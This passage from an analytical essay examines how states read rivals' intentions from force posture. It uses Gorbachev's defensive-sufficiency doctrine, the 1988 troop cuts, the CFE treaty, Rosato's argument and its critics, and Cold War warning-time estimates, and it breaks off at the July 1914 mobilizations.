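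Some features of the Soviet posture did not fit a plan to attack soon. In the mid-1980s, for example, Soviet forces in Central Europe were about 170,000 men short of their wartime strength. The posture gave NATO good reason to keep strong defenses, but it was weak evidence of whether Moscow wanted a war.

### The Berlin declaration and the battle of Kursk

Mikhail Gorbachev and other party officials began to speak of "reasonable sufficiency" soon after he took power. They generally meant enough force "to repel aggression, but insufficient to conduct offensive operations." Officials used a related term, "defensive sufficiency," when they applied the idea to the size, organization and strategy of the armies in Europe.

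The Warsaw Pact's leaders endorsed the idea in East Berlin on May 28 and 29, 1987. The United Nations' *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative* (1987) lists a separate document on military doctrine among the results of their meeting. *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker* (1987) had summarized the doctrine for East Germany's leader nine days earlier. According to that summary, the Pact would never attack unless attacked, would never use nuclear weapons first, and had no territorial claims on anyone.

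A hostile alliance could have made all three promises. They were not entirely new either, since in the German text of the communiqué (reproduced on the website gvoon) the members declare "again" that their doctrine is defensive. But the members also said that it made sense to reduce their forces to the level defense required, and outsiders could check that against what the armies did.

The declaration left open how an army would defend itself without attacking. Andrei Kokoshin, deputy director of a Moscow institute that studied the United States, and Valentin Larionov, a general and military theorist, took up the question in August 1987 with an article on the battle of Kursk. In the summer of 1943, Soviet commanders knew that the Germans would attack there and chose to wait for them behind minefields and many lines of trenches. Once the German attack stalled, the Soviets counterattacked and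 by autumn had driven the Germans back to the Dnieper. Kokoshin and Larionov used the battle to argue that a well-prepared defense could defeat a powerful attacker. Kursk was a good example for persuading Soviet officers, who associated defense with the disasters of 1941.

Kursk was a poor example for reassuring NATO, because the army that won there had large reserves of tanks and advanced hundreds of kilometers afterward. In June 1988 Kokoshin and Larionov published a second article describing four ways two rival alliances might prepare for war.

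| What each side does if attacked | Historical example | Would the other side find its forces reassuring? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterattacks at once and carries the war onto the enemy's land | Much of Soviet planning after 1945 | No |
| Defends first, then advances deep into enemy territory | Kursk, 1943 | Hardly, because it needs a large attacking force in reserve |
| Drives the invader out but stops at the border | Khalkhin Gol, 1939, where Soviet troops expelled a Japanese force from land claimed by Mongolia | Partly |
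| Holds its ground and makes only small local counterattacks | None | Yes |

The fourth option resembles the West German designs for non-offensive defense, and the two groups knew of each other's work. Late in 1987 Boserup, von Müller and two colleagues wrote to Gorbachev about their ideas and received a favorable answer.

Few senior Soviet officers would go further than the second option. During the Berlin meeting, a young West German landed a light aircraft near Red Square, which gave Gorbachev a reason to dismiss his defense minister. Dmitry Yazov took over the post two days after the landing. In a book published that year, Yazov wrote that defense alone could not rout an aggressor and that Soviet troops must be able to follow a defense with a decisive offensive. Early in 1988 Ivan Tretyak, the head of Soviet air defenses, publicly called Nikita Khrushchev's unilateral troop cuts of around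 1960 a rash step that had badly hurt the army.

Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, helped to write the new doctrine. He later described a plan to fight only defensively for the first weeks of a war while governments tried to end it. He left his post in the week that Gorbachev announced large unilateral cuts. Many Western observers took his departure as a protest, but Akhromeyev cited his health and stayed on as an adviser to Gorbachev.

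Officers in the other Warsaw Pact armies also worried, because a defense that gave ground would give up their countries first. When Keßler (1987), the East German defense minister, reported on Yazov's account of the doctrine, he stressed the need to defend the Pact's territory right at the West German border. Stoecker (1988), in *Eastern Europe's northern tier and proposed changes in Warsaw Pact military doctrine*, suspected that Polish and Czechoslovak officers were also unenthusiastic about the doctrine.

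The officers' resistance would have made a change in posture more informative, but there was little change to observe until the end of 1988. The CIA estimated that Soviet military spending had kept growing by about 3 percent a year since 1985, and had found no major weapons program that Gorbachev's economic policies had clearly slowed.

### The speech of December 7, 1988

*Mikhail Gorbachev's Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988* announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people within two years, regardless of arms talks with the West. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and disband. Assault-landing and assault river-crossing units would also leave with their equipment. In all, the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from the three countries. The divisions that stayed would lose many of their tanks,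 and Gorbachev promised that their structure would become "unambiguously defensive." Across Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union, the cuts would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft.

Washington had not expected the cut. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told senators that anyone who had predicted such a cut a week earlier would have been called crazy. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes government records, also concludes from CIA estimates written before and after the speech that the agency was surprised. President-elect George Bush met Gorbachev that day and said he would need a little time to review the issues. The National Security Archive (2008) blames Bush's caution for the loss of at least a year of arms reductions.

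Skeptics had reasonable questions. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* asked whether the 500,000 soldiers to be cut would come from combat units or construction brigades, and noted that a shortage of recruits was making it hard to maintain such a large army. According to World History Commons, some members of the Bush administration thought Gorbachev was trying to separate the United States from West Germany by encouraging West Germans to oppose new short-range nuclear weapons.

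### Why the assault units mattered more than the totals

The reduction of 500,000 troops was weak evidence of Soviet aims. It came to less than a tenth of Soviet military manpower. The number of draft-age men had fallen for most of the 1980s, and the army had lowered its standards to fill its ranks. A hostile government equally short of recruits and money might have made the same cut, and could have started with the soldiers it needed least.

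The planned withdrawal of about half the Soviet tanks in Eastern Europe was better evidence of defensive intent, because tanks would have led any attack. But defenders use tanks too, and more than 5,000 would remain.

Assault-landing troops arrive by helicopter or parachute behind enemy lines, and assault-crossing units carry the first troops and guns over a river on amphibious vehicles and ferries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika*, Western experts believed these forces would seize key points deep in NATO territory and bridgeheads across Western Europe's rivers. An army defending East Germany might have used them in a counterattack, but it needed them far less than an army trying to reach the Rhine. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* called their withdrawal perhaps the most important part of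 the speech.

These units were also small, so removing them would save little, and a government that wanted only to save money had no particular reason to include them. But wanting to impress the West while giving up little was a reason to include them, so the value of the evidence depends on how willing a government with that motive would have been to lose them.

Some invented figures show how withdrawing assault units can be stronger evidence of peaceful intent than troop cuts alone. Suppose there are 100 hostile and 100 peaceful governments, all short of money and recruits, and that 40 of the hostile ones and 50 of the peaceful ones cut their armies heavily. The chance that a government is hostile is 50 percent before the cuts are considered and 44 percent among those that make them. If 8 of those hostile governments and 30 of those peaceful ones also withdraw their assault units, the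 chance that a government taking both steps is hostile is 8 in 38, or 21 percent.

Most of this gain could be lost because the assault units could return quickly. Gorbachev promised to disband the six tank divisions but only to withdraw the assault units, and helicopter-borne troops could fly back from the western Soviet Union within days. If the option of a quick return made 20 of the 40 hostile governments willing to withdraw their assault units, the observer's estimate would drop only from 44 percent to 40.

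### What American analysts found

The National Intelligence Estimate of February 1989 concluded that Gorbachev's reasons for the cuts were mainly economic, but also political and military. The analysts reasoned that withdrawing the six tank divisions would have been enough if he had wanted only a political effect. They expected the Pact's ability to attack to decline, but still thought that Soviet forces could drive deep into NATO territory after a general mobilization and that Soviet commanders would prefer to attack in a war.

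The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed about the purpose. He thought Moscow was talking about sufficiency mainly to raise Western hopes of arms reductions and weaken support for new NATO weapons. He expected the Soviet Union to return to its old way of arming, despite the expense, if Gorbachev had not achieved his minimum goals by the mid-1990s. An American estimate reproduced in the document collection Making the History of 1989 gives some support to the idea of a pause. It found strong economic pressure for cuts, but also that Soviet arms factories already had most of the equipment needed for the weapons planned through the early 1990s.

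In April 1989 the National Intelligence Council's *CIA National Intelligence Estimate* proposed watching over the next two or three years for three developments that would give clearer evidence of Soviet intentions: real liberalization in Eastern Europe, full implementation of the cuts, and a substantial shift of defense factories to civilian production. Soviet acceptance of liberalization was the most demanding test, because a government that still wanted to dominate Europe would have been very reluctant to lose its allies.

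By September the cuts in Eastern Europe were about half complete. The figures below come mostly from an October 1989 memorandum that the CIA has since declassified.

| Soviet forces in Eastern Europe | At the start of 1989 | Promised withdrawal | Share promised | Withdrawn by September 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 600,000 | 50,000 | 8% | 31,800, by Moscow's count |
| Divisions | 30 | 6 | 20% | 3 |
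| Combat aircraft | 1,600 | about 320 | 20% | 180 |
| Tanks | 10,600 | 5,300, including some in Poland | 50% | 2,700 to 2,800 |
| Air assault units | 8 | 8 | 100% | 4 |
| Assault-crossing units | 7 | 7 | 100% | 2 |

The analysts judged that the withdrawal was real but differed from what Soviet officials had described. In January 1989 Akhromeyev said the Soviet army would destroy all 5,000 tanks leaving Eastern Europe. By July Yazov was saying that some were going to units inside the Soviet Union, where American analysts saw them replace much older models. Most of the departing divisions' artillery and armored carriers went to the divisions that stayed, whose artillery battalions grew from 18 guns to 24.

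The analysts thought the new divisions had lost too much armor to attack well, so they did not share skeptics' concern that the smaller force might end up stronger. Most motorized rifle (mechanized infantry) divisions in Eastern Europe were losing about 40 percent of their tanks. Tank divisions were replacing one of their three tank regiments with infantry, which made them better at holding ground. The air force had changed less. Half of the light bombers in the forward area moved to the western Soviet Union, but they could have returned quickly.

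The assault-crossing units were the slowest to leave. Only two had left by September, and no more had left by January 1990. Some of their equipment apparently went to other units in East Germany. The delay and the apparent transfers were a better reason for doubt than the dispute over scrapping tanks, because the promise to withdraw these units was among the strongest evidence of defensive intent in Gorbachev's speech.

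In April 1990 the National Intelligence Council called the reductions and the Soviet proposals for an arms treaty "convincing indicators" that Moscow intended to cut its military burden, but only "consistent with" a move toward a defensive doctrine. It had also lengthened its estimate of the warning NATO would get before an attack.

By then, political changes had altered the military situation more than the speech had. Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, whose armies had made up nearly half of the Pact's first wave in Central Europe. Moscow had agreed to remove all its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary by mid-1991, so at least 11 divisions would go home instead of six.

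### The treaty of 1990

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in Paris on November 19, 1990. It set equal limits on the two alliances' forces between the Atlantic and the Urals, including 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 6,800 combat aircraft each. The Warsaw Pact had nearly 50,000 tanks in that area in 1988, so it had to give up far more than NATO. No single country could have more than 13,300 tanks. The treaty also limited each alliance to 740 armored bridge-laying vehicles in active units.

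The treaty's cuts would take longer to reverse than Gorbachev's unilateral ones, because states had to destroy most of their surplus weapons or convert them to other uses, and other members could send inspectors. The treaty was therefore better evidence of Soviet plans for the next few years than his speech had been.

The Soviet general staff somewhat weakened the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe as evidence of defensive intent. Before the signing, it moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armored vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. Moscow then claimed that several army divisions it had transferred to the navy were exempt. These actions were consistent either with saving good equipment from the scrapyard or with hoping to bring it back later. After Western protests, the Soviet Union agreed in June 1991 to count the naval units' weapons against its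 limits and to destroy part of what it had moved.

By the end of 1995 the treaty's members had eliminated more than 50,000 weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

### Economic need, changed aims or domestic reform

The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline left Soviet leaders with little choice but to retrench. If they are right, a hostile government in the same position would have made similar cuts, so the cuts were weak evidence of peaceful aims. The cuts would also have lasted only as long as the economic trouble. Soviet generals had supported Gorbachev's plan to modernize industry partly because they expected better weapons from it later.

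Economic need can't fully explain the Soviet cuts. Growth had been slowing since the 1970s, yet Leonid Brezhnev's government kept adding divisions. Economic need also doesn't explain which forces Gorbachev chose to remove. The analysts of February 1989 thought the direct savings from the unilateral cuts probably mattered less over the long term than the chance to slow NATO's modernization and so spare Moscow the cost of matching it.

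Robert English, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, gives more weight to ideas. He argues that other leaders could have answered the same decline with harsher policies, but Gorbachev and his advisers had come to see the West differently. If he is right, Soviet restraint should have extended beyond the army, and it did. In his UN speech, Gorbachev called freedom of choice a universal principle to which "there should be no exceptions." When Communist governments fell in late 1989, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

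Holding Eastern Europe by force would have been expensive, so economic need can also explain some of this restraint. But a government that still hoped to dominate Europe would probably not have given up its buffer, its allies and half its forward tanks within two years. Together, these concessions are much stronger evidence of changed aims than the troop cuts alone. Reagan had already changed his mind by the spring of 1988, based on other evidence. Rosato argues that even Gorbachev's later concessions could not reliably reveal his intentions.

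The third explanation is domestic reform. Under Brezhnev, professional soldiers had come to dominate military doctrine, and Gorbachev wanted the party to regain the power to decide how much defense was enough. American analysts believed he promoted sufficiency mainly to strengthen his control over military spending. A policy aimed at his own generals was less likely to be a show for NATO, so it was more credible evidence of what his government wanted. This domestic motive also tied the policy to his survival in office.

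In August 1991 Yazov joined other senior officials in a coup against Gorbachev, but it collapsed within three days. If it had succeeded, the new government could not have recovered the tanks the army had already scrapped, but it could have sent assault units back to East German territory, where Soviet troops remained until 1994.

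## The argument that intentions cannot be known

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argues that great powers can rarely be confident that a rival means them no harm, whatever it says, builds or gives up. In 1990, for example, nobody in Washington could prove that Soviet aims were peaceful, even though Moscow had let its allies go and begun to scrap its tanks. If Rosato is right, force posture shows what a rival could do but very little about what it plans.

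### Rosato's premises

Rosato uses "intentions" to mean a state's plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. He explains his reasoning in an interview (Zhang's *Sebastian Rosato on the US-China Collision Course*, 2017) and a policy brief (the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, 2015). He begins with the fact that intentions exist in the minds of a few decision makers, where outsiders cannot see or measure them. In November 1937, for example, Hitler told five of his ministers and commanders that he meant to seize Austria and Czechoslovakia. Foreign governments could estimate how many tanks Germany had, but they did not hear what he said.

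The few people who know a state's plans keep them secret. Rosato says there is next to no evidence of a high official revealing a great power's intentions. One exception is Hans Oster, a senior officer in German military intelligence, who repeatedly told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin when Germany planned to attack in the west. Hitler kept postponing the attack, and by May 1940, when the last warning proved right, many Dutch officials no longer believed Oster's warnings. The case supports Rosato in one respect, since even a direct report from inside the German command did not make its recipients confident.

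Observers usually have to rely on indirect evidence, which Rosato argues fits both benign and hostile plans. Knowing that a state wants security is little help, because it could seek security by cooperating with its rivals or by destroying them. Early in the Cold War, the United States considered both courses toward the Soviet Union. Arming is just as ambiguous, as the European powers found before 1914. A state's past conduct is a guide only if the same leader still has the same goals in the same circumstances.

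Rosato also dismisses membership of international institutions as evidence of a state's intentions. He says that the major security institutions have neither required states to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties against those that break the rules. This understates the United Nations Charter, which forbids its members to threaten or use force against other states. But the permanent members of the Security Council can veto any penalty against themselves, so a hostile great power among them gave up little by signing.

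Governments also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor may act peacefully so that its victim lowers its guard, as Hitler did in the 1930s, and a peaceful state may act aggressively to deter attackers.

Finally, plans change when leaders or circumstances do, as Jervis also conceded. Rosato considers this the greatest difficulty, because it would remain even if a state could read its rival's present plans perfectly.

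### From uncertainty to competition

Mearsheimer (2025) cites Rosato for the claim that intentions, especially future ones, are difficult to discern with confidence. He adds that no authority above states can protect them from one another, and that a war between great powers may destroy one of them. A careful government will therefore arm in peacetime, which creates a security dilemma for its rivals.

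As evidence that intentions change, he cites how quickly alliances reversed after 1945. That year the United States was allied with China against Japan, and with the Soviet Union against Germany. Within about five years China and the Soviet Union were its enemies, and Japan and West Germany were becoming its allies. These examples show that a friendly state can become hostile, but they don't show that observers couldn't see it happening. The Chinese Communists won a long civil war in full view of American diplomats, and Japan and Germany changed under military occupation.

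Mearsheimer's argument is most persuasive when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose an unprepared state would lose 1,000 units of value in an attack, and could prevent the attack by using 100 units to prepare. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 10 percent. If the attack would destroy the state, a loss of 100,000 units, preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.1 percent. Hardly any observer could be sure enough of a rival to put the chance below that.

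Rosato expects the same competition between the United States and China if China becomes equally strong. He told Zhang that both might have benign intentions, but that neither could convince the other that it had them and would keep them. He thinks arms racing and a search for allies would then be inevitable, and war would be possible.

### The end of the Cold War

In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato tests his theory on five cases in which scholars have thought that great powers came to trust each other. They include relations between Germany and Russia under Bismarck, and between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 (listed in Irfan's 2023 review). The end of the Cold War is the hardest case for Rosato, because Gorbachev gave up so much that a hostile Soviet government would have wanted to keep.

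Rosato argues that the two superpowers remained acutely uncertain about each other throughout. In his view, the Soviet Union stopped competing because it could no longer afford to, and American leaders could accept its retreat without trusting it.

There is good evidence that American leaders doubted Soviet intentions. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, said on television that the Cold War was not over. That September Bush signed a directive that sought changes in Soviet forces and institutions that Moscow could not reverse without great economic and political harm to itself. In 1990 his government also insisted that a united Germany belong to NATO and that American troops stay in Europe. Both measures would have protected the West if Soviet policy had changed again.

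But Bush also acted as though the danger had fallen. In August 1990 he announced a plan to cut the American armed forces by about a quarter over five years. Rosato could reply that the Soviet army was going home, so the United States was safer whatever Moscow intended. That is partly true, but the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons and a very large army at the time. The record suggests that American leaders were never certain of Soviet aims but became much less worried about them.

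Irfan objects that the Soviet case is a weak test of a theory about great powers. Britain gave up competing with the United States around 1900 because it had more pressing rivals elsewhere, but the Soviet Union could not keep up with its main adversary. He suggests that the Soviet Union may therefore no longer have been a great power in the relevant sense. If so, the case is also weaker evidence against Rosato, since the Soviets may have made their cuts more out of economic need than because their aims were peaceful.

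### Four critics

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen answered Rosato's article in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), an exchange of letters in the journal *International Security*. Each had already published a theory of how states learn about one another, or of what they should do when they cannot. In his writings, Rosato objects to each kind of theory.

Glaser argues that uncertainty is not enough to make competition the best policy. A government that is unsure of its rival's intentions has to compare the risk of restraint with the risk of an arms race that leaves both sides worse off. Restraint can also be evidence of peaceful aims, as in his example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

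Rosato replies that great powers rarely make large cuts, because cuts leave them vulnerable and may make them look irresolute. They also have too many missions to buy mainly defensive weapons just to reassure others. His reply explains why such evidence is scarce, but it does not answer Glaser's point about the risk of competing. In the earlier example, preparations cost 100. If they also made an attack more likely, the government would have to add the expected harm from that extra risk to the 100.

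Kydd looks for evidence in situations where a greedy state would be tempted to take advantage. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), he argues that a state's ideology, its treatment of minorities and weak neighbors, and its arms policies can reveal whether it seeks only security. He also thinks the intentions of modern democracies are especially easy to read because they debate their policies in public.

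Rosato answers that even in a democracy a handful of people hold the plans for using force against a major rival, and that they can lie about them. Leaders also have secret information and a reputation for expertise, which help them win public support. He is right about limited operations. Richard Nixon's government bombed Cambodia for 14 months from March 1969 while hiding it from the public and most of Congress. A plan to conquer a great power would be harder to hide, because it would need years of spending that a legislature has to approve. An observer can therefore learn more from open politics about the chance of a long-prepared war of conquest than about that of a sudden air strike.

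Haas argues that leaders judge a foreign government by how far its ideology differs from their own. In his account, Reagan and his advisers came to trust Gorbachev largely because Gorbachev was liberalizing Soviet politics, which fits the reasons Reagan gave. In the Belfer Center brief, Rosato objects that great powers have often threatened or fought others that shared their ideology, and that nationalism usually matters more to them. Communist China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance in 1950 but fought on their border in 1969. Haas attributes their split to growing disagreement over what communism required. Even if he is right, an observer in 1950 would have had to foresee that disagreement to predict the split. His theory is also mainly about what leaders believe, and they can be wrong to trust a government that shares their ideology.

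Owen argues more narrowly that liberals expect a foreign country they consider liberal to be peaceful, and press their own government not to fight it. In the winter of 1895 to 1896, when Britain and the United States quarreled over Venezuela's border, liberals in both countries campaigned against war. Rosato's main counterexample to theories of this kind is the First World War, in which he says Germany, itself a liberal great power, fought four others: Britain, France, Italy and the United States.

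Counting Germany as liberal is debatable, since the emperor, not parliament, could dismiss its chancellor. Owen's theory also depends on what liberals abroad thought of Germany, and by 1914 many of them considered it an autocracy. But the political scientist Ido Oren has shown that Woodrow Wilson, as a scholar, admired the German state before it became an enemy. If people stop calling a country liberal once they quarrel with it, the label results from their suspicion and is not independent evidence of the country's aims.

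### Uncertain but not unknowable

Oriana Skylar Mastro, who studies the Chinese military at Stanford University, argues that scholars have made the problem harder by asking about intentions in general. APARC's *Problems with Revisionism*, a summary by her research center, gives her five propositions:

- An intention is a deliberate plan to use certain means for some end, which makes it different from a wish or a motive.
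- What a state wants to achieve is a separate question from how it plans to achieve it.
- Analysts should ask whom an intention harms or benefits, because "revisionist" and "status quo" too easily become words for bad and good.
- A state's intentions differ between issues, and even within one issue.
- Uncertainty about intentions does not make them unknowable.

On the last point she simply asserts that "current intentions are knowable to a great degree." The claim is easier to defend for a specific plan than for a state's aims as a whole. In September 2015 Xi Jinping said in Washington that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By then China was building a runway on each of three reefs there, long enough for any of its military aircraft. An observer who trusted the runways more than the statement would have been right, since China later put missiles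 on all three reefs. The same observer could have learned much less from the runways about whether China planned to invade Taiwan.

Mastro's distinction helps separate the claim that a great power can never be certain of a rival's intentions from the claim that evidence should hardly change its estimate of them. The debate often merges the two. Rosato's premises support the first claim well. He comes close to making the second when he writes that observable evidence can reduce uncertainty only marginally at best, but his premises don't establish it, because an act can fit both peaceful and hostile plans and still be much more common among peaceful states.

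Suppose an observer puts the chance that a rival is hostile at 20 percent, then sees the rival withdraw forces in a way that peaceful states do four times as often as hostile ones. The odds of hostility fall from 1:4 to 1:16, or a chance of about 6 percent. If every hostile state would attack, and an attack would mean a loss of 1,000 and preparing a loss of 100, then preparing is worthwhile at 20 percent but not at 6 percent. If an attack would mean a loss of 100,000, preparing is worthwhile at both. Evidence that falls far short of certainty can therefore change a government's best decision, though it may not when the state's survival is at risk.

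Even marginal evidence can add up. An observer who starts with a 50 percent estimate that a rival is hostile, then finds five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to come from a peaceful state as from a hostile one, should lower that estimate to about 3 percent. Rosato's best answer is that a hostile government that wants to look peaceful might arrange all five, in which case they would count for little more than one. Such deception is less of a worry when the evidence consists of concessions that would spoil an aggressor's plans.

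Rosato's premises also seem to rule out too much, because they imply that states cannot credibly show they are willing to fight. A government's willingness to fight over a disputed territory is as hidden as its wider aims, and the government has strong reasons to exaggerate it. Yet Yoder notes that scholars now almost take for granted that states can strengthen a rival's belief in this willingness, while a prominent group of theorists considers reassurance effectively impossible.

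People may also fail to change their minds when the evidence warrants it. *Price of Peace* reports two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program. Those who least needed reassurance were the most likely to update their beliefs, so a costly signal drove opinions further apart. This finding concerns how Americans interpreted a concession and does not establish how strong the concession was as evidence. But it suggests that a state could prove a good deal about its aims and still not persuade the people who fear it most.

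### When intentions change

An observer who concluded in 1990 that Gorbachev had no plan to dominate Europe by force was probably right. That judgment gave no information about the intentions of Vladimir Putin, whose army invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

Plans can also change while the leader and the goals stay the same. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan studied 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, and dispute the common view that China wants to replace the United States as the leading power. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* defends their use of messages that the Chinese government repeats to its own people. These are less likely to be meant to deceive foreigners, though foreigners can read them too. In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) reply that Beijing takes more risks as its capabilities grow,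 even if its goals have not changed. In Mastro's terms, China's ends could stay constant while its plans for reaching them became more dangerous.

She adds that a state's future intentions depend largely on what happens when it pursues its present ones. A rival's later plans therefore depend partly on how other states treat it now. A government that arms heavily because its neighbor might become hostile in ten years may help cause that hostility.

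Posture cannot reveal what a future government will want, but it can limit what that government can do soon. The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Because the victors had imposed them, these limits were not evidence of German aims even in 1932, let alone of what Hitler would want when he became chancellor in January 1933. But the limits did delay Hitler, who brought back conscription in 1935 and did not attack Poland until more than six and a half years after taking office.

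A simple calculation shows how much such a delay can matter. Suppose an observer knows for certain that a rival's government is peaceful today. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that a hostile government replaces it, and a hostile government never leaves. The table shows the chance that the rival will be both hostile and ready to attack by a given date. In one column the rival could restore its attacking forces within weeks, and in the other it would need four years.

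| By the end of year | Forces return within weeks | Forces return in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |

The peaceful government and its chance of falling are the same in both columns. The slower reversal cuts the danger by more than three-quarters over five years, but by only about a third over ten, because a hostile government has more time to take power and rebuild. An observer can therefore rely on a posture that is slow to reverse for the first few years without knowing who will govern. Over longer periods, Rosato's warning applies to both columns.

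The reversal time may be shorter than it looks. During the 1920s Germany secretly tested tanks and trained pilots in the Soviet Union, so it did not have to start from nothing in 1933. The delay also helps other states only if they notice the rebuilding and respond. Hitler announced his air force and conscription in March 1935, but Britain did not introduce peacetime conscription until the spring of 1939.

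## Warning time and the speed of mobilization

An observer who cannot tell what a rival will want in ten years may still be able to tell whether it is about to attack. Before starting a large war, most armies have to call up reservists, hand out ammunition and move troops and supplies to the border, and their neighbors may notice. Mobilization latency is the time a state needs to turn its peacetime forces into forces ready to attack. Warning time is the time between detecting preparations for an attack and the attack itself.

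### From the first signs to a ready defense

In its warning time, a defender must work out what a rival's preparations mean, decide how to respond, and then move its forces into position. Suppose a rival starts preparing on day 0. The defender's intelligence service notices on day 4 and concludes on day 9 that an attack is likely, and its leaders order mobilization on day 12. If the forces need 14 days to get into position, they will be ready on day 26.

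| | Rival needs 30 days | Rival needs 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Defender detects preparations | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| Leaders decide to mobilize | Day 12 | Day 12 |
| Defender's forces are ready | Day 26 | Day 26 |
| Rival can attack | Day 30 | Day 14 |
| Warning time | 26 days | 10 days |
| Result | 4 days to spare | 12 days late |

Quicker decisions would not be enough against the faster rival. Even if the defender's leaders mobilized at the first signs, on day 4, their forces would be ready on day 18, four days late. The defender would have to keep more troops ready in peacetime, which could alarm the rival and shorten the rival's own warning time.

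Assessment is slow because early preparations are ambiguous. Troop trains may only be taking soldiers to an exercise, which is one reason European states agreed in 1975 to announce large exercises in advance. Intelligence services try to save time by preparing lists of the signs they would expect to see before an attack. Leaders may also hesitate because mobilization takes people from their jobs and may frighten a rival that was only training. If the rival mobilizes slowly, they can wait for better evidence.

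When a rival's forces are slow to mobilize, the absence of preparations is also good evidence that it won't attack soon. Suppose the chance of an attack within the next month is 2 percent. Nine in ten states planning one would already show signs of it, and so would one in ten states with no such plan. If the observer sees no signs, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. But if the rival always keeps its whole army at the border, fueled and at full strength, it will look the same whether or not it plans to attack, and the estimate stays at 2 percent. Such a state may be peaceful and only afraid of a surprise attack, but its neighbors still lose the evidence that could have reassured them.

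### How soon could the Warsaw Pact attack?

Before 1975, American analysts assumed that a Warsaw Pact offensive in Central Europe would involve 85 to 90 divisions and follow weeks of preparation. The CIA's *Soviet Concepts for Initial Military Operations Against NATO in Central Europe* (1977) explains that they stopped assuming this because a large buildup might provoke NATO to build up too, or to strike first, and the Pact would then lose the initiative.

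The CIA's 1978 National Intelligence Estimate, *Warsaw Pact Concepts and Capabilities for Going to War in Europe*, compared four possible attacks that differed mainly in the number of fronts (wartime commands made up of several armies). The last column of the table gives the warning time that American agencies expected in September 1989, before allowing for Gorbachev's troop cuts.

| Attack | Divisions | Preparation time, 1978 | Warning, 1978 | Warning, 1989 |
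|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing start | 10 to 15 Soviet, perhaps several East German | Under 24 hours | Hours, perhaps with no firm judgment before the attack | — |
| Two fronts | About 40 | 4 days | 3 days or more | — |
| Three fronts | 50 to 60 | 8 days | 7 days or more | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Five fronts (five or six in 1989) | About 90 | About 2 weeks | About 12 days | 4 to 5 weeks |

For attacks with two or three fronts, the 1978 figures for warning are only a day shorter than the preparation times, because the analysts were confident they would recognize a move to full readiness within a day. They would tell leaders that the Pact was taking steps that would let it go to war soon and that war had become more likely, but they did not expect to know when or where it would attack, or whether it would attack at all. The same activity might mean that the Pact was preparing to defend itself or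 to bargain harder.

NATO's 15 governments would have had to act on that information. Soviet planners thought that NATO, with French help, could field more than 35 divisions in five days and about 50 in 30 days, though the CIA thought the Soviets sometimes exaggerated NATO's abilities. If the governments had spent two of their seven days agreeing how to respond to a three-front attack, they would have had five days to mobilize, and so roughly 35 divisions against the attackers' 50 to 60.

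The agencies disagreed about when the Pct would settle for a small, hurried attack.

Analysts at the CIA and the State Department thought the Warsaw Pact would attack with two fronts only if it believed that NATO was about to strike. The Defense Department's agencies thought it might also do so in a political crisis, to forestall NATO's mobilization. If they were right, NATO could have provoked an attack by mobilizing as a precaution against one.

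A September 1989 reassessment revised the 1984 estimate *Warning of War in Europe*. The CIA and the other agencies now expected Soviet planners to prefer an attack with four fronts in the first wave and one or two behind them. The Warsaw Pact could cut the warning time to as little as two weeks for this attack, or one week for a three-front attack, by skipping the training its reservists needed after mobilizing. The analysts thought Soviet commanders would consider doing so very risky.

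The analysts gave three reasons for the longer warning times. Soviet planners had come to think NATO was stronger, Soviet peacetime readiness had changed, and the analysts themselves better understood how the Soviet Union would go to war. The third reason has nothing to do with Soviet restraint, and it suggests that NATO may have had more time in 1978 than it believed. Gorbachev's cuts would add about two weeks to the warning of a four-front attack if he completed them and NATO kept its own forces at the same level.

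Arms control would not lengthen the warning time for every kind of attack. The analysts noted that if a treaty shrank the Soviet army, the Soviet Union could keep the smaller army at higher strength and attack for limited aims with about as little warning as before. They doubted it would want to, because even a small attack could lead to nuclear war.

### The mobilizations of July 1914

In the summer of 1914 the European powers could see one another preparing for war, but they could learn little from the preparations about who wanted one. On June 28 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, obtained a promise of German support, and declared war on July 28. Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, had begun preparatory measures two days earlier.

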